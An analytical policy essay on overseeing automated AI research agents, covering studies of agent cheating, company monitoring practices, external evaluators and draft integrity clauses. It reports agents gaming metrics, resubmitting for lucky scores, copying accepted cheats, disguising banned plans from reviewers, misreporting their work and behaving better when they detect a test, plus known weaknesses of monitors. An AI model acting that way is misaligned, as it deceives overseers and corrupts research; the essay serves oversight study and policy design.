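Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents with 28 human researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures studied. The humans had up to eight hours to write up a method, and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the paper reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%.

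Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The humans could not test an idea and revise it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so selection inflates it, as it would the best result from 20 random seeds.

After the runs, a monitor scanned all 1,601 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 then read each flagged transcript in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 transcripts, or 2.4% of the total. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score; one agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. Only one cheat reached the top three for its failure, and none became the method that the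 study reports.

The 2.4% includes only cheating that one copy of Opus 4.8 recognized in other copies' work, so the true rate is probably higher. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents in both studies shared their findings and code on a forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a trial on sycophancy, agents closed 17.1% of the gap, down from 23.3%. That was a single run, but it suggests that companies will want their research agents to read one another's work.

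Shared work can also spread cheating. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis before collecting the data. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round it worked.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing special cases for them, and required the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

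Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In other experiments, Vaid tested cause and effect more directly by planting the cheat. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Luna's starting rate was high because its instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with no teammates, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they didn't.

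Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission, but a rejected cheat still gives the next agent an example of code that passes.

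Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and no submission carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

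How agents respond to an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Luna accounts for about 80% of the agents in Vaid's study. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A company should therefore test its own agents instead of relying on a developer's reputation.

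A leaderboard of experiments is the closest thing in AI research to Vaid's record. If an agent reaches the top by picking a lucky seed, other agents can see how it got there and that the system rewarded it. No one has shown that cheating spreads this way among a company's research agents. But Chen and colleagues' agents read a leaderboard before choosing each new method, and their most common cheat was resubmitting in the hope of a lucky score.

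### How well AI judges research

Reviewing research is much harder to automate than flagging banned commands. A monitor can flag a banned command without understanding the experiment, but a reviewer has to decide whether the question was worth asking and whether the evidence supports the answer.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested part of this skill in August 2026. Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals on AI safety, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, with strong confidence, preferred one by at least two points out of five. Other researchers agreed with that choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' agreement was within the range of chance.

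A score of 60% on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same proposals appear in several pairs. Some of the models' mistakes were basic. Reversing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that answered the prompt closely, despite instructions not to.

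Humans were not very reliable on this task either. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models could form a considered opinion, because the people had about ten minutes per proposal and the models had no web search. The objection is reasonable as a criticism of the absolute scores but less persuasive as an explanation of the gap, since the humans were similarly constrained.

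Models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed problem and asked them to design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two findings are compatible because a model can be good at improving a score but poor at judging which research is worth doing, and a reviewer needs the second ability more.

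Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, with people grading the results. An October round gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the leaders averaged 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results, which include newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, but no model met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference would be a poor choice to check experiments run by copies of itself.

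An agent's account of its own work can also mislead a human. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's description of its solution looked honest. The numbers in the description turned out to differ from those in the code. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on research runs at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, describes a researcher who knew the task well but missed that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric, which was visible in the logs.

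### What small models and artificial tasks leave out

The target models in the main experiments had between two and seven billion parameters, and a training run took half an hour. An agent could try hundreds of methods, so the obvious way to cheat was to repeat runs until one got a lucky score. Nobody does that when a run occupies a large cluster for weeks. Cheating in frontier research would more likely involve choosing a weak method to compare against, stopping when the results look good, or leaving out an unfavorable measurement. The 2.4% rate provides very little evidence of how often that happens.

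Chen and colleagues ran one experiment closer to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The checkpoint trained on this data scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent could only change the data, and the audit covered only failures that people already knew how to measure, so it was not designed to detect any new problems the agent might have introduced.

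Vaid's tasks are also artificial because every problem contained a test that code could not pass without cheating. Companies don't publish how often their agents face such tests. Such tests do exist outside experiments, because OpenAI's agents spent July working on many hacking tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

Laboratory rates of misbehavior may also be too low because some models behave better when they know they are in a test. In peralice's small and tentative experiment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment measured agents' behavior. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

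*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reaches a preliminary answer of no, which suggests that full automation of AI research is also still some way off. Rules written today would apply to a mixture of human and agent work. None of these experiments provides a cheating rate for that mixture, but they show which kinds of cheating are possible, which is enough information to draft rules.

### Research-integrity clauses

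A specification could not apply strict rules to every half-hour experiment without bringing research to a halt. It could apply them to "decision results", meaning results that a company cites when it decides to train, release or use a model, or to change a safeguard. The best-supported requirement concerns the test itself:

A decision result must hold on test data that the agents could not read, alter or query during the work. At least one test must use data from a different source.

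Wen and colleagues' agents extracted answers from a server that returned only scores, so hiding the answers is not enough to protect them. Some of the agents' shortcuts also worked on test data that the researchers had deliberately made different, and the researchers found the best method's weakness on coding only by trying the method on a new kind of task. An assessor could check the server's log for earlier queries.

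> Before an experiment starts, the agent must record its question, data, measure and planned number of runs somewhere it cannot edit them. The company must keep the code and score of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and report how many runs preceded the result.

Two-thirds of the cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed were repeat submissions, which look legitimate individually. A record of discarded runs exposes them, and an assessor could check the reported number of runs against the cluster's list of jobs. Good research often departs from its plan, so the rule should allow dated amendments that give a reason, as Vaid's protocols did.

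A separate team must repeat each experiment whose result is used to make a decision. The team must work from the written description, with new seeds and with agents that have not seen the first team's transcripts or shared records.

If a method does nothing and scored well only because of a lucky seed, the expected gain in a fresh run is zero. The requirement for agents with no exposure to the original work is based on another of Vaid's experiments, in which agents worked on two problems in one conversation. Of the agents shown a teammate's accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replication has two weaknesses. First, copies of the same model may repeat an honest mistake, so the separate team should include people and preferably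 a different model. Second, a company cannot repeat its largest training runs, so the team would have to retest saved checkpoints from those runs and repeat the experiment at a smaller scale.

> A company must not mark work as accepted in a record that agents can read until the work passes tests hidden from them. The company must move work rejected for cheating out of that record and keep a copy for auditors.

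Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting work, and the experiments support this well. Whether moving rejected work helps is still a guess, and Vaid lists it as a question for future research. A company could try it with little effort and measure the effect on its own agents.

Each quarter, people must read at least 100 randomly chosen experiments from start to finish, including the code and discarded runs, whether or not a monitor has flagged them.

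Anthropic likewise concluded from the April study that people would have to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. If 2.4% of experiments involved cheating, a sample of 100 would contain at least one case about 91% of the time, and a sample of 30 about half the time. Reviewers have to choose the sample without using the monitor's flags, since its purpose is to find what the monitor missed.

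Reviewers can read an experiment and still miss what is wrong with it, as the case at Arcadia Impact shows. The company should therefore add some experiments with known faults to the sample and record how many the reviewers catch. AI can still help by listing every place where an agent's report differs from its code, leaving people to judge whether the difference matters. The number of experiments people can read this carefully will probably limit the size of the sample.

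## How Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their agents, and what outsiders can check

Even if people read 100 experiments from start to finish every quarter, most of what a company's agents do will be checked only by software. Anthropic and OpenAI both run automatic monitors over their internal agents. Anyone writing rules for those monitors needs to know what the company records, how much of it the monitors examine and how quickly, what they flag, who reviews the flags, and who can stop the work.

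Anthropic and OpenAI have answered some of these questions publicly. For the rest, outsiders depend on a few evaluators whom the companies have given access. Both companies expanded that access in the autumn of 2026, on rather different terms.

### What the companies monitor

OpenAI explained much of its current practice in August, after the Hugging Face incident. The table compares that account with what an assessor would need in order to check it.

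| Question | OpenAI's practice as of August 2026 | What an assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| What does it record? | Agents' written reasoning and their use of tools | A time for each action, which the transcripts of the July incident lacked |
| What do monitors cover? | All reinforcement learning; all tests with tools that involve a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; every use with tools for models of Astra's class | The share of these sessions that a monitor did examine |
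| How fast is detection? | A target of 30 minutes to notify staff once a monitor surfaces something | A limit on how long the monitor may take to surface it |
| What gets flagged? | Signs of misalignment, and risky actions, which an automatic reviewer checks before the agent takes them | The share of harmful actions that gets through |
| Who reviews alerts? | Security staff and other responders | The number of alerts each person handles, and how often they dismiss one wrongly |
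| Who can stop the work? | Responders, who should pause it if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-severity alert is false | The name of whoever may restart it; OpenAI was still drafting that rule |

The coverage requirement describes what OpenAI intends to monitor, not what it actually monitors, but it is still useful because it is easy to check. It covers "all" sessions of a given kind, so a single unmonitored training run would break it. A rule to cover "most" internal work, which was roughly OpenAI's practice before July, would be much harder to check.

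The delay target is weaker. Suppose a monitor reads each transcript when the session ends, and a session lasts nine hours. If an agent did something harmful in the first hour, the monitor might not read about it until eight hours later. OpenAI would still meet its target if staff heard about it half an hour after that.

Anthropic also monitors its internal agents. The company's August 2026 Risk Report has one section on the risks of automated research and another on misalignment in high-stakes settings. After the summer's incidents, both companies reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, so their leaders can evidently slow a large program. A monitoring rule has to ensure a different ability, which is to stop a single agent even outside working hours.

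Outsiders have tested both companies' monitors. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities.

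These tests show that there can be ways past a monitor even when its coverage figure is high. They do not give a detection rate, because a skilled person looking for holes behaves differently from an agent doing its job, and finding five holes does not show how often agents use them. The work took one or two people less than a month, so a requirement to repeat it for each major model would not be a heavy burden.

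Measuring detection rates repeatedly matters because the monitors' task is changing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported on December 2, 2026, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A company that measured its detection rate in March therefore cannot assume the same rate for the model it trains in December.

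METR has also argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of what they did. Companies would then give the transcript store the same protection as model weights. This is a sensible priority because every other figure in the table depends on accurate transcripts.

### The public report and the private one

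Anthropic's August Risk Report has a public and a private version, and the differences between them show why outside access is useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above twofold.

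METR read both versions and calculated from figures in the private one that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which made the company look further from a worrying number. Something similar could easily happen with monitoring, where a high published average can hide a kind of test that nobody monitors.

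Outside reviewers can't settle whether a company's report is right just by reading the private version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only the report can catch a bad inference, but they will repeat the company's error if it has miscounted its own alerts.

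Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report was a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents used inside AI companies. The four companies accepted this outside examination months before either Anthropic or OpenAI announced a program of embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems.

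### What METR wants to find out

On October 14, METR published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. Investigators would first survey the misbehavior already observed in a company's agents. They would then test whether that record understates the risk, which would require transcripts, model checkpoints and a lot of computing capacity.

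The survey alone would be an improvement, since nobody outside the companies can say how common such behavior is. But a short list of incidents could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors are poor. Without the second part, a company that switched off its monitors would look best because they would detect no incidents.

Investigators who have the transcripts can search them for cases the company missed. Suppose the company's monitor found 40 cases of agents tampering with test results. Investigators search the same transcripts by a different method and find 30 cases, including 20 that the monitor had already found. The monitor therefore caught two-thirds of the cases in the second search. If it also caught two-thirds of all cases, there were about 60, and the company's count is a third too low.

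Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that the two searches miss different things, but two language models reading the same written reasoning would probably miss many of the same cases, such as those where the agent wrote nothing incriminating. The overlap between their findings would then be too large and the estimate of the total too low. Using the cluster's access records for the second search would be more informative.

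An investigator can put a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model, into situations that nobody has tried and see whether it misbehaves when it has more opportunity or reason to. With several checkpoints from one training run, the investigator can also find out when a behavior appeared. The results can mislead, because a model that misbehaves under strong provocation may never do so in its ordinary work, and a model that recognizes the test may behave better than usual.

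METR's investigation of the July incident used about $300 of computing per transcript, so examining 10,000 transcripts as closely would cost about $3 million. Transcripts of ordinary coding work should cost less to examine, but an assessor without a computing budget would be limited to a small sample.

OpenAI has since agreed to something close to a trial of this approach. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR may sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and the monitoring records for that run. It sets its own priorities within the run and can try to provoke misbehavior as well as search for it. The two organizations have also agreed in principle to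 another test of OpenAI's monitors.

This would be the most valuable kind of outside work available for a specification, because it could provide the detection rate, which a company cannot get from its own logs.

### Two kinds of access

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same.

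Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

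Six METR staff have desks and company equipment at Anthropic. They have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

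OpenAI signed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe those two assessors' terms in some detail.

| Company and assessor | What the assessor examines | What it can use | What it can publish |
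|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks across the company, including the speed-up of research | Most tools open to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its conclusions, without a veto; Anthropic can redact sensitive material |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehavior in one very large training run; later, the monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its results, with confidential material removed |
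| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Results on released models only, with redactions |
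| OpenAI: Goodfire | Signals inside a model during training | Internal workings of models | Lessons as the work proceeds; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to research agents. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not elicit such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that a monitor reading the models' reasoning could detect an attempt. The second of Apollo's two reports will cover the third and fourth claims.

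Transluce's staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about it. This restriction would matter a great deal if it became common, because research agents often run on internal models. If the internal model deceived its testers and the released one did not, Transluce's public report would cover only the released one. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority would learn of the problem, but nobody outside OpenAI's governance would.

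Apollo can publish what an employee tells its team in discussion only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks, for example, Apollo can check the logs. A claim such as "we saw the warning and decided it could wait" is much harder to verify, and that sort of fact mattered most in June. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

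Apollo considers these rights to explain its own limits essential, and Transluce has a similar right. Transluce will report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives, then to the board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly.

Giving reviewers broader access has not so far let the public see more. Despite its employee-like access, METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic but not most of the best evidence for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Jurkovic and colleagues had nothing redacted, although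 they worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto their entire review.

The subject explains this better than the contract does. How a company speeds up its research is a trade secret in a way that its reasoning about misalignment is not. That is mildly encouraging for monitoring rules, because coverage, delay and detection rates would not help a competitor train a better model. Publishing only the totals would keep the useful details from attackers. A clause on publication might read:

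> The company must not redact total monitoring coverage, detection delay or detection rate from an assessor's report. The assessor must list the access it requested but did not receive, and state which conclusions depend on redacted evidence.

### Whether METR is independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with a flat no. Written in September, it responds to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and raises four objections.

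Gyges considers social ties the most serious of METR's conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit.

The second objection is that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The third is about money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. It has also received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded that program. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof. The last objection is that METR has no authority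 over Anthropic, which can end the arrangement whenever it likes, unlike a bank with its supervisor.

Events since September have resolved some of this. By Gyges's count, the six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff. That is a substantial share, but METR can hire more people, having reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The $10 million, if included in that sum, is only about a seventh of it. METR also published findings in November that a friendly auditor would not choose to publish. It thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it criticized the company's public description of its speed-up.

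These findings are only modest evidence of independence, though, because METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, the conclusion that mattered most to the company. Anthropic has written that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An investigation that uses hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of a company's tokens depends on that company operationally in at least one sense. A government could fix this by paying for the tokens, or by requiring companies to provide them on terms that an unfavorable report could not affect.

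The objection about authority holds for any voluntary scheme, including the audit pledge that both companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei's comparison with a bank supervisor was wrong, but Gyges goes too far in treating it as a deliberate attempt to sabotage regulation, because ties and weak powers are evidence of a poor arrangement, not of bad faith. A specification should not rely on an assessor whom the company can dismiss. At a minimum, it should require a fixed term, and public notice with reasons if the company ends the arrangement early.

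Gyges proposes having an outside firm review METR for conflicts of interest, which would be cheap and would settle some of the argument. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. The same rule should cover all assessors. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

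### Whether OpenAI's access is too narrow

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements because the company voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations. But he objects that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised on September 12. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reads that omission as a sign that the company is backing away from the promise.

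There is little dispute about the limits on outside assessors' access to OpenAI. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

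OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

This defense has some merit. METR can probably learn more about a training run from its checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records than from unrestricted access to the company's offices. Some restrictions also have good security reasons. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI's requirement that assessors handle confidential material on company devices in company offices is a fair response to that kind of risk.

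But the company chose the run, and the July incident began in an area OpenAI was not monitoring. An assessor who saw only the company's largest training run might have missed both the unmonitored hacking tests and the May warning that led to no action. Access to internal messages, or permission to hear employees' concerns without first telling management, would have given the assessor a better chance of finding them.

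A rule on assessors needs to provide for both in-depth study of one subject and freedom to examine other activity, because they serve different purposes. The rule could let the company and the assessor agree on the main subject, and reserve part of the assessor's time, perhaps a fifth, for agent activity that the assessor picks from the computing cluster's records without the company's approval.

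### Whether it is too early to audit

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July incident, doubts that verification is the right goal. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests.

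Auditors need a standard to audit against, and Cotra thinks the prerequisites for one are missing because people outside the companies have no shared understanding of how large the risk currently is, what companies do about it, or how well those efforts work. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should work like scientists, producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators are not lying, but they should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement calls.

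Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence itself. Competitors could copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going faster, could contribute. Outsiders could also tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one.

That last reason is the best reply to Gyges. If METR's evidence were public, anyone could check its reasoning, and its friendships would matter much less. The same reason also reveals a disagreement with Anthropic, which plans for evaluators to see the evidence and for the public to receive a reasoned conclusion with whatever evidence can be shared. METR's November report was much closer to Anthropic's model than to Cotra's. Cotra had acknowledged in September that redactions would make full transparency impossible, but the report lost most of the best evidence, which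 is a large concession.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes.

Cotra's argument is persuasive for claims that a model is safe, but it applies much less to claims about monitoring. Auditors could start now by checking records to see whether a transcript exists for each of 500 sessions, whether an alert reached someone within ten minutes, or whether a monitor was running on a particular test. None of this requires a mature science of misalignment. Claims about the detection rate fall between these checks and claims that a model is safe. Planted examples show how well a monitor catches misbehavior that people have thought of, but only the open-ended investigation Cotra describes could show how well it catches the rest.

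A company could pass all of those record checks and still have agents that deceive it. An assessor should therefore certify only that the monitoring ran as the company described, not that the agents are safe.

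## Two government standards and a worked specification

An audit can confirm that monitoring ran as the company described it, but this is less useful if the description is vague. Two governments have published texts that could make such descriptions more exact. Australia has a technical standard for the AI agents its government agencies use. The White House has an agreement with six AI companies, which is not itself a standard but commits the companies to writing some. Neither Australia's monitoring criteria nor the US agreement includes figures for coverage or detection delay, so a drafter would have to supply them.

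### Australia's criteria for monitoring agents

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wrote its rules on agents as an addendum to a technical standard for AI in government. Statement AGT.8 covers monitoring. Its one mandatory criterion is that agencies "continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with its environment". A second, recommended criterion is that they set up a central "control tower".

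The compulsory criterion requires ongoing testing and monitoring of each agent and of the system as a whole. The standard gives 13 examples of what this "may include", which the table groups by how easily an outsider could check them.

| What an agency may monitor | Could an outsider check it? | What a specification would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent keeps to its permissions, such as a ban on deleting audit logs | Yes, by having a test agent try the forbidden action | A list of permissions for each agent |
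| Processor use, token use (the amount of text processed) and slow responses, with alerts | Yes, from the alert settings | The level that sets off an alert |
| Changes in the agent's environment, such as new authorizations | Yes, by comparing the change log with the monitor's log | A deadline for noticing a change |
| Who is responsible for which monitoring | Yes, if the agency wrote it down | A duty to write it down |
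| Sequences of actions, contact between agents, and their use of tools and memory | Partly, from records | What each record must contain |
| Failed tool calls | Partly, from error logs | How quickly someone must respond |
| Misuse of tools, injection attacks, and poisoned or leaking memory | Partly, by planting an attack | A detection rate |
| Unexpected behavior | Only if the agency first recorded what it expected | That record |
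| Goal drift, and conflicts between agents or their goals | No | An agreed way to measure either |

The word "may" weakens the requirement because it makes all 13 examples optional. An agency that tracked only its agents' processor use could fairly claim to comply, and an assessor could prove a violation only where an agent had no ongoing monitoring at all. The requirement is still worth having. OpenAI's automated monitors did not run on its hacking tests before July, and a rule that every agent must have a monitor would at least have required someone to justify the gap.

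The standard suggests, as one example, allocating monitoring responsibilities so that they don't overlap. This saves a small agency money, but it would be a mistake on a research cluster, because two monitors that work in different ways will catch some harmful actions that either alone would miss.

The control tower is a single place where managers can see which agents are running, what they cost and whether they follow the rules. It may also keep audit trails and respond automatically to incidents. A company with hundreds of research agents would need something similar, but that system would also be a prime target for attack. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The Australian criterion does not require agencies to keep the control tower out of their agents' reach.

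None of this was written for AI research. An alert for high processor use makes sense for an agent that sorts a department's email, but a research agent is supposed to keep many processors busy. The standard also binds agencies only in their own use of agents, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The text is two pages long, including a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of controls and audits:

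1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

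The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. It also quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

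For research agents, the most useful words in the Accord are "during training", because they make it apply to a model long before its release. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The words "as intended" are the least useful, because a company that intended its monitor to examine 5% of sessions would pass if the monitor did so.

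The audit therefore depends on the standard the company sets for itself. On December 3, the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could establish |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team exists |
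| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who it is, if the company says so |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | What the announcement contains |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether it met, though missing the date would not break a promise to "aim" |

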